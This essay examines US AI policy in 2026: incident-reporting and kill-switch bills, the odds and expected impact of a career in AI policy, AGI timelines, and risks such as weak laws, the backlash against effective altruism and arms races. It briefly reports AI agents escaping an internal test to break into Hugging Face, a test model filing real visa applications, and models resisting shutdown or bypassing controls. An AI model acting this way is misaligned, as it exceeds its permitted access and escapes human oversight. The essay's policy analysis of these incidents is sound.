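So far, opponents of preemption have kept Congress from overriding the states for about 18 months. That left time for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law after the Senate vote. It also preserved state AI laws unrelated to catastrophic risk, some of which may be badly designed. Blocking preemption can't reduce catastrophic risk by much more than the states' current and future frontier AI laws do.

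### The federal bills of 2026

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would give companies seven days to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most dangerous ones. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), incidents would include a model's attempts to bypass controls, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown, and fines could reach $2 million.

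The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on July 23, goes further. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Defying such an order could cost $20 million a day.

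#### Would they have covered the Hugging Face hack?

The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to that hack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

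The bill's financial test may create another gap. The bill covers a system only if training used more than $100 million of computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the revenue has to come from that system, a company could release its most capable model and remain outside the law for months. The exemption for tests is reasonable when a model misbehaves in a sealed environment, since companies shouldn't have to report every such incident, but it makes less sense once the model has got out and attacked somebody else. A staffer who knows how companies test models could fix this by adding a sentence.

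The Incident Reporting Act is better evidence of foresight, since Moran introduced it before the hack became public, but five months later it hasn't passed.

#### Who is moving the bills?

As usual, the public doesn't know which aides were behind these bills. Lobbyists told Irwin that Moran was subtly nudging other Republicans towards a stronger position on AI safety. Moran rejects this and says that members make up their own minds. The lobbyists may still be right, because a Republican who wants to persuade colleagues has good reason not to boast about it.

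The hack was probably more important than any legislator. After it, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, began negotiating an AI safety bill. Sources told Semafor that the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). If they are right, someone outside policy influenced three senators by resigning from a technical job. But the sources are anonymous, and senators may prefer to credit a worried scientist rather than complaints from voters.

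Voters had become worried. The Alliance for Secure AI told Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. The Alliance is an advocacy group and its question was easy to agree with, so the poll can't show how much voters care about AI safety compared with, say, rent. But it helps explain why senators as far apart politically as Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders were both offering AI bills by September.

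#### Where the bills stand

None of this has produced a statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate bills without a date for a vote: a kill switch bill from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, a ban on superintelligence from Sanders, and a safety bill from Hawley (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal publicly pressed congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up the kill switch bill (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*).

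Democrats made more proposals in October. One would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer also proposed a bill that combines parts of Moran's two bills.

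The White House moved faster than Congress, without a new law. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the response may matter more than the incident. The White House's response resembles what Moran's bill would require, but there is no public evidence that the bill inspired it, and the incidents alone could explain it. It is also unclear what would happen, without a statute, to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

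Lieu still wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends in early January, but the bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to introduce it again in January. That would give their staff a chance to revise it to cover models that escape during a test. Its prospects in the House will also improve then, because Lieu becomes chair of the Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post there. The bill will still need support from Republicans like Moran, because Trump promised before the election to be "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won.

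## How much difference can one career be expected to make, and is there time?

Most people who go into AI policy will probably never change an important decision. The argument for entering the field depends on the few who will, and on how much those changes would lower the risk. In *Working in US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours made three rough estimates of a person's prospects. Checking them shows what we would need to estimate the effect of one career, though they don't provide that estimate themselves.

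### The odds of a senior job

The article estimated that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service (SES), but its own figures give about 2%. Newer figures give even less. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026) lists 6,647 SES members in April 2026, and the Office of Personnel Management's *SES Member Profile* shows that about 75% of members worked in the Washington area in 2010. If that share still holds, about 5,000 of the article's 370,000 Washington employees, or 1.3%, are in the SES. The average employee would then spend about six months of a 40-year career there.

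The chance of ever reaching the SES is higher than 1.3%, because several people hold each post in turn. If members stay for eight years, five people can hold a post over 40 years, and the chance rises to nearly 7%. If the average employee leaves government after 15 years, the chance is only about 2.5%. So 6% may be a fair guess at the chance of promotion for people who stay in government, though it is too high as an estimate of the share of their careers they would spend in the SES.

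80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average. It had earlier estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to get elected to Congress had a 1 in 12 to 1 in 8 chance, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staff. This suggests that people with elite credentials have much better odds, but most people considering AI policy don't have a Harvard or Yale law degree.

A bigger problem is that very few senior jobs involve AI, as the charity says in a footnote. Its target was 20 senior offices, out of about 11,000 SES and politically appointed posts. If the government assigned senior officials at random, about one in 550 would land in one of those offices. People choose what to specialise in, so the real odds are better, but aiming for a senior post doesn't guarantee one in AI.

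The career route has also narrowed. Government Executive (2026) reports that the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service (SES) fell from nearly 8,130 to about 5,840 in the first year of Trump's second term. Political appointees now hold 11.7% of filled SES posts, above the legal cap of 10%. A future president may fill the empty career posts, which would help people who are one level below those posts at the time.

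### Why 200 entrants?

The article's second estimate, 200 entrants, comes from dividing those 20 posts by a 10% chance of reaching one. The article gives no evidence for the 10%, and changing it changes the estimate greatly. Filling the same 20 posts would take 1,000 entrants if the chance were 2%, or about 67 if it were 30%.

The calculation also ignores turnover. If each official stays for two years, filling 20 posts for a decade takes 100 people, which means 1,000 entrants at a 10% success rate. But if the most important decisions all come in one year, 80 of those 100 officials will not be in office at the time. High turnover makes room for more people but lowers each one's chance of being in office for those decisions.

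### How much money does an official control?

The third estimate divides the federal discretionary budget, which Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of government. The article's text gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the results match $1.7 trillion, the 2022 figure in one of its footnotes. The charity seems to have updated the table but not the sentence that introduces it.

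| Group | People | Budget per person, as published | Using $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

Each row divides up the same money. An appointee can't fully control $425 million if the managers and staff below control it too. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this double-counting and calls the figures more of an upper bound. It guesses that they greatly overstate the influence of junior staff and understate that of senior staff.

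The method also gives odd results when the government shrinks. According to the Pew Research Center, the number of federal workers fell from 2.31 million to 2.07 million during 2025. The average budget per worker therefore rose by about 11%, but the people who kept their jobs didn't gain 11% more influence.

Money is a particularly poor measure of influence over AI. CAISI's $10 million budget is about the amount listed in the table for two average employees in Washington, yet its staff test the most capable models in the world. The charity itself says many important actions on AI, such as negotiating an international agreement, would cost the government little.

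### A worked estimate

A more useful estimate would multiply five quantities:

$$\Delta = p \times t \times s \times c \times r$$

- *p* is the chance of getting a relevant post.
- *t* is the chance of holding it when officials make an important decision.
- *s* is how much the person raises the chance of the better decision.
- *c* is the share of that increase that a replacement would not have supplied.
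- *r* is how much the better decision lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

The result, *Δ*, is the expected reduction in the chance of a catastrophe from one person's attempt at this career. All the numbers in the table are illustrative guesses. The last column shows *Δ* as one factor moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Reduction in risk, per million |
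|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant post (*p*) | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.45 to 6.75 |
| Right time (*t*) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 to 4.5 |
| Shift in the decision (*s*) | 0.5 points | 5 points | 20 points | 0.23 to 9 |
| Not supplied by a replacement (*c*) | 5% | 30% | 70% | 0.38 to 5.25 |
| Effect on risk (*r*) | 0.01 points | 0.5 points | 2 points | 0.05 to 9 |

Suppose 1,000 people set out on this path. With the middle numbers, 100 of them get a relevant post, and 30 hold it when an important decision comes up. Each of the 30 raises the chance of the better decision by 5 percentage points, so together they change about 1.5 decisions. Their replacements would have achieved 70% of that, which leaves 0.45 decisions. If each better decision lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, the 1,000 careers together lower it by 0.225 percentage points, which is 2.25 in a million per person.

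If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, 2.25 in a million is equivalent to saving 2,250 lives, which is a lot for one career. But the estimate falls to 0.05 lives if every factor takes its low value, and rises to about 500,000 if every factor takes its high value. With a ten-million-fold range, the estimate can show which assumptions matter most, but not that the career is worthwhile.

The effect on risk is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, since it varies by a factor of 200 while the chance of a relevant post varies by a factor of 15. This partly reflects the choice of ranges, but the effect on risk should have the widest range because there is the least evidence about it. Fellowship programmes publish some data on how many people get in, and political scientists have measured some of what aides change, but nobody has measured how much any AI policy lowers the chance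 of a catastrophe. People still disagree about whether the chip export controls of 2022 made an AI takeover less likely. If a policy increases the risk, *r* is negative and so is the whole estimate.

Someone who triples their chance of getting a relevant post, perhaps with a better degree, triples their expected effect, but switching from a policy worth 0.01 points to one worth 0.5 points multiplies it by 50. Most applicants would therefore probably benefit from spending more time working out which policies matter, even though they will never be sure of the answer.

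The model assumes that the factors are independent, but more senior jobs are harder to get and also allow more influence. It also covers only one decision, while a long career might include several, as well as many changes too small to call decisions. 80,000 Hours quotes Barack Obama comparing the government to a supertanker, where a slight turn of the wheel can eventually lead to a completely different place. If policy mostly works like that, more people have some effect than the model implies, though each effect is smaller.

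### What would the replacement have done?

The fourth factor, *c*, measures replaceability. Suppose a committee hires a machine learning engineer whose work raises the chance of a well-designed testing requirement by 10 percentage points compared with leaving the post empty. The runner-up, a capable lawyer, would have raised it by 7 points. The engineer's counterfactual impact is 3 points, or 30% of the apparent impact.

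How much more one candidate would achieve than the runner-up depends on the task. An engineer adds little by pointing out that a bill exempts every AI company, because almost any competent official would notice that. Far fewer would notice a loophole in the technical limits of a chip rule. A candidate's concern about catastrophic risk could also make a difference if the runner-up would have traded away a testing requirement.

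A new entrant adds most where no replacement exists. If a fellowship puts an AI specialist in an office that would otherwise have none, *c* may be close to 100% for technical work, although another applicant might have won the same fellowship. *c* is probably lowest for well-known White House jobs, where the president's party can choose among many strong candidates with similar views.

The gain also depends on what the runner-up does instead. The field gains more than 3 points if the lawyer joins a think tank and works on the same bill from there, but not if the lawyer goes into tax law. This makes replaceability hard to estimate even after the fact, because nobody tracks the careers of runners-up.

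### Is it reasonable to act on a small chance?

In the model, 97% of people never hold a relevant post at the right time, so the median career changes nothing. 80,000 Hours also calls the path a big, low-probability bet and warns that it may not suit people who would lose motivation knowing they would probably achieve very little.

Some people reject this kind of bet in principle, because expected value can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. Someone could promote a scheme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and, whenever a listener hesitated, claim that even more lives were at stake. Philosophers call it fanaticism to always follow such reasoning, and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with simple expected value when probabilities are tiny.

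Policy careers don't seem to involve probabilities that small. With the middle numbers, one person has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of changing an important decision, and a group of 1,000 has roughly a 1 in 3 chance of changing at least one. Most people accept that it can be sensible for a large group to do something, such as voting, even though any one member's action will probably make no difference.

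The lack of data is a stronger objection. People who buy fire insurance also act on a small probability, but insurers have counted fires for centuries. Most of the policy estimate comes from the optimistic cases. Even a 1% chance that all five high values are right adds about 5 in a million to the estimate, more than double the middle result. A person who compares several careers by guesswork will also tend to pick the one they have overestimated most.

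None of this makes the career a bad choice, but the estimate shouldn't persuade anyone to give up a job where they can see they're doing a lot of good. It has more weight for someone choosing between policy and an ordinary corporate job.

### How soon might it be too late?

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different things. Several are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

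- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance in late November that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in November. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.
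- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, puts this above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows progress, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports.
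- A panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in April and May had a median date for AGI of 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Its definition was demanding: AI had to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Forecasters with the best records on world events underestimated AI the most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and people who predict next year's progress well may still be wrong about when AI will be able to do everything.

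#### How long influence takes

Careers in the civil service advance slowly. Members of the Senior Executive Service had an average of 22.8 years of service in 1996, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *The Fact Book* (1997). Someone who joined the civil service in early 2027 would reach that average in late 2049, around the panel's median date for AGI. Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015) found that only about 4% of members were under 40, and most of those were not career officials.

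Careers advance much faster in Congress, where 80,000 Hours says a strong performer can potentially go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. Officials also told 80,000 Hours about a shortcut that works across government, which is to find somebody who is rising quickly, earn their trust and become indispensable to them. The officials thought this could bring more influence sooner than almost any other route, especially for a newcomer who is lucky in their choice of mentor.

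The table compares some common routes with the political calendar. The dates are estimates for someone who starts in 2027.

| Route | When it might bring influence | Political situation |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced specialist hired directly | 2027 | Trump and a Democratic Congress |
| Fellowship, after applying in August 2027 | Late 2028 | Presidential election |
| Junior job in Congress | 2029 to 2030 | New president |
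| Three-year law degree | 2030 or later | New president |
| Six-year doctorate | 2033 or later | After the 2032 election |
| Promotion to the SES | 2040s | Unknown |

If Legg or Patel is right, officials may have to deal with AI that can do most AI research while Trump is still president. Most of the people who will advise them are already in government or will join it this winter. A junior aide hired in January could still help one of these advisers. If Erdil's median is right, at least three presidential elections will take place before AI can do this, and a person starting now has time to get a degree, lose a job when their party loses an election and try again for another.

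There may still be chances to influence policy after AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours expects the most pivotal moments to come when companies or governments first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future, which might happen later. Governments would still have to decide who may use such systems and for what. But if AI systems escape human control first, even a well-placed official may have no decisions left to make.

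### Should people plan for the early dates?

In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. AI companies might automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI between 2028 and 2030. Bottlenecks might delay automated research until the early 2030s. Or the current approach might stop yielding progress, leading to a plateau of several decades.

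Some people argue for acting as if the first scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. Todd replies that a new graduate can do little by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful. Todd therefore suggests that young people plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest one, and that established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, focus on the next few years.

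The 10 and the 100 are guesses, but the reasoning is easy to test with made-up numbers. Suppose a graduate can take a job in Congress now or go to law school first. The job gives them 3 units of influence if the key decisions come before 2030 and 6 if they come in the 2030s. Law school gives them none in the first case and 10 in the second. If decisions matter equally in both periods, the job is better when the chance that they come before 2030 is above 57%. If early decisions matter twice as much, because fewer people are ready for them, that threshold falls to 40%.

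Many of the forecasters above would put the chance that high, so for most people who can get a job in Congress, the job looks better than a long degree. The job also has some value in both periods, while the degree is useless in the first. Someone who shares the panel's median of 2050 could reasonably choose the degree.

80,000 Hours similarly advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to move into AI work earlier while still building some career capital. It suggests congressional jobs because many require only a bachelor's degree. It makes an exception for people who are highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027, because even a modest effort to build career capital may not help them in time. Legg's forecast is now close to that view, which looked extreme when the charity published the advice in November 2025.

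Few newcomers need to wait ten years to be useful. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate how long this takes than underestimate it. In *Why AGI could be here soon*, the charity suggests that people who can't get a relevant job straight away spend one to three years building skills. Some subjects, such as how companies should report escaped AI agents, are so new that a person who studies one closely for a year could know more about it than most of the officials responsible for it.

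### Policy, technical research or donations?

Technical safety research has some advantages over policy. A researcher doesn't need a particular party to win an election, and can often find out within weeks whether an idea works. But a method for controlling AI systems reduces risk only if companies use it, so the value of technical work is also very uncertain. Neglectedness no longer gives either field much of an advantage.

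Automation might make policy careers more valuable relative to technical safety research. Patel cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI can soon do much of the technical safety work as well, an extra human researcher may add less. A senator will presumably still want human advisers, and the law requires human officials to make many decisions. But a researcher who directs a hundred capable AI agents might achieve far more than a researcher can today, so this argument could easily be wrong.

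For most people, how much better they would be at one job than the other probably matters more than the difference between policy and technical work. An excellent engineer who dislikes meetings should probably do technical work. Someone whom neither field suits could consider the many jobs that support them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd says organisations also struggle to find people for operations, management and communications.

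Donating is the main option for people who can't change jobs, and it may be better than policy work for some who can. Suppose a think tank offers someone a job and, as in the middle case above, 30% of their work there would not have been done otherwise. If employing someone in the field costs $200,000 a year, a donor could add the same amount of work for $60,000 a year. A software engineer who can give more than that might therefore do more good by turning the offer down and donating. If half of the donation only replaces what another funder would have given, the engineer would need to give $120,000 a year to add the same amount of work.

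80,000 Hours argued in 2019 that working in government should usually do more good than earning money to donate. It reasoned that fewer people compete for influence than for pay, so a government job should bring control over more money than an equally difficult job in business. It accepted that officials can't spend public money as freely as donors spend their own, but thought the argument still held.

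The argument works best for jobs that donors can't create. If an aide on an Appropriations Committee raises the chance of doubling CAISI's $10 million budget by 5 percentage points, and a replacement would have achieved 70% of that, the aide's expected contribution is $150,000 a year for testing AI models, much more than most people could donate. An equally talented aide who spent the year on farm subsidies would contribute nothing to AI safety, and could have done more for it by donating a few thousand dollars.

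## How can such work do harm?

A career in AI policy does harm if it advances policies that raise the risk from AI, and the more successful the career, the more harm it does. The damage can also last. 80,000 Hours warns that a federal policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

### Laws that miss the threat

80,000 Hours uses the opioid laws of 2016 and 2018 as a warning. They dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was spreading. Opioid deaths nearly doubled, from about 42,000 in 2016 to about 82,000 in 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress was already late in 2016, when fentanyl and similar drugs killed more Americans than either heroin or prescription pills did.

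But this example doesn't show that the laws made anything worse. Both laws expanded treatment, and the 2018 act was also meant to catch fentanyl in foreign mail, so deaths might have risen further without them.

An earlier measure did backfire. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and inject. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that many users switched to heroin, and that the change led to one extra heroin death for each prescription opioid death it prevented.

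AI laws could fail in either way. Better training methods could produce dangerous models below the computing threshold in the California and New York laws, and developers who want to avoid the rules will have a reason to use those methods. The Kill Switch Act already has a similar problem, since it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face hack.

Letting an agency update the threshold helps if it has competent staff and wants to keep the rule strict, but it could also use that power to loosen the threshold.

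### False reassurance

A weak rule can do harm if people become less careful because of it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Airlines relied on that certificate to fly the plane, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Government tests of AI models could mislead people in a similar way. A company can truthfully tell a senator that CAISI tested its latest model, but CAISI can't block a release and no longer publishes its research. Its officials have also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Someone who hears only that "the government tests these models" would probably imagine stronger oversight.

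A weak rule can do harm if it makes a strong one less likely to pass. Suppose a disclosure law would cut AI risk by 5%, and a strict licensing law would cut it by 40%, with or without the disclosure law. If Congress has a 30% chance of passing the licensing law when there is no disclosure law, the expected cut is 12%. If passing the disclosure law lowers that chance to 15%, the expected cut falls to about 10%. The disclosure law helps only if the chance stays above 20%.

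The numbers are invented, and in practice a weak law may even raise the chance of a strong one. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework only because OpenAI had published it. The public doesn't seem reassured. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll, taken about nine months after California's SB 53 took effect, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. I worry more about legislators, since some are looking for a reason to vote against a stronger bill.

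### The backlash against effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours and many of the first people to work on catastrophic risk from AI came out of the movement.

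80,000 Hours warned in a 2019 article that someone from a niche community who behaves badly in government can hurt everyone else from that community who wants to work there. In its current review, the organization adds that tying AI safety to one ideological camp makes AI safety easier for opponents to dismiss.

Both things have happened to some extent. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most prominent donor, was convicted of fraud in 2023. That October, POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI staff across Washington. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

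The attacks grew much harsher in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

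In a memo that also went round the White House that month, one of Trump's political advisers accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of its builders. Amodei denies being a member, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

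Conservatives aren't the only critics. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Crozier (2026) makes a related charge in the Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. AI safety advocates can therefore be accused both of hating the AI industry and of working for it.

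#### Did it cost influence?

Such work has probably made it harder for some people to get access to government. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird", a senior official told Curi and Caputo. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall during onboarding. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Burns's time at Anthropic is an obvious possible reason, but nobody has confirmed it.

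There is less sign that the attacks stopped any policy. In October, a month after criticising the ideology behind AI safety, Michael got the job of designing a process for companies to report AI incidents. Republicans and Democrats both kept writing safety bills. After the midterms, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) connects the cancellation to the Democrats' victories. This suggests the administration had started to see closeness to AI companies as a political problem too.

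The administration would probably have opposed regulation even if effective altruism had never existed. Forlini attributes its opposition mainly to a fear of losing ground to China and a worry that slower AI development could sink the stock market. The movement was an easy target, since 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey, but officials who wanted to dismiss AI safety could have found another. So far the effective altruism label seems to have hurt people more than policies. That risk matters much more to someone who hopes for a political appointment under a Republican than to an analyst at the Government Accountability Office.

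### Privately funded fellows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in the federal government. Horizon and other fellowships rely on this arrangement. Critics object that it also lets a donor pay for staff who help write rules the donor cares about.

POLITICO's 2023 investigation found more than a dozen AI fellows with Open Philanthropy funding. According to Lazzaro's summary, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. According to an extract in The Living Library, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, and critics feared its focus on long-term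 risks would distract Congress from rules on present harms.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest and would bar fellows from working on any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests. Fellows also shouldn't draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their funders could gain, according to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article that draws on POLITICO's reporting.

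Stretton describes this as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress, which conflates two worries. The first is that the funder wants to make money. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but as a donation to a nonprofit, not an investment. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, did invest in Anthropic, so this worry has some basis. The second is that the funder wants particular policies for sincere reasons. This seems more plausible to me, and it would still be a problem in a democracy because nobody elected the funder.

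Fellows have worked on policies that many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Horizon's own profiles of two fellows, one who worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one who studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both then got offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who also hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

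Horizon answers that it has no policy goals and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices alone direct fellows' work. The Washington Examiner found some support for this. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation or against apocalyptic claims about AI.

That is a good answer to the charge that Horizon instructs its fellows, but a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. People who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for an AI fellowship, and an office that gets a free AI specialist will probably do more on AI and less on other issues, such as housing. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing what offices sponsored before, during and after a fellow's stay with what similar offices without a fellow sponsored over the same period.

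The alternatives also have problems. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for a group of AI fellows that AAAS sent to Congress, an arrangement closer to what Stretton describes. An office with no fellow at all may get its technical advice from lobbyists. Public money would avoid both conflicts, but Congress has been unwilling to spend much on its own expertise.

### Arms races and state power

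AI policies that aim to keep the US ahead of China could backfire if each side responds by moving faster. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the US still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a note to the 2019 article from 80,000 Hours, Ben Buchanan, who later advised Biden on AI, says that a country must both avoid racing and convince the other side that it isn't racing.

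The article also cites *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between AI developers who can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. If two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Here *s* is the chance that the leader's AI causes no disaster, and it can't exceed 1. *Δ* is the size of the lead, on a scale where dropping every precaution is worth 1. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if the developers don't mind losing to each other and 1 if they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

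Chip export controls could increase both the lead and the enmity. In the model, if the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.5 but enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to about 63%. If enmity stays at 0.5, the chance rises to 100%. The model leaves out a lot, including anything governments might do to the winner, but it correctly shows why people who agree that the controls slow China down can still disagree about whether they make the world safer. They may disagree about how much the controls increase enmity.

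Arguments about China can also undermine safety rules at home. Scribner reports that the administration says the AI safety movement's approach would make the US fall behind China. Someone who wins support for chip controls by insisting that America must win the race makes that argument more persuasive, even if they also want mandatory tests for American companies. *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026) argues that governments already put military usefulness ahead of good governance, and that this weakens independent oversight.

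Supporters of the controls reply that a bigger lead gives American companies time to be careful. This argument is stronger when the same people also push for safety rules at home and talks with China.

#### Powers that outlast their authors

New security powers can also help a government abuse its own citizens. The PATRIOT Act allowed investigators to demand business records relevant to terrorism. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale.

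A staffer who drafts an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems should expect something similar. The staffer may be thinking of an AI agent that has escaped human control, but a later president could use the power against a company that refused to help with surveillance. Congress can require a court's approval first, though that would delay the response in a real emergency. Both sides in the argument over Anthropic's draft bill had reasonable fears, and no wording would fully satisfy both.

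### Regulating too early

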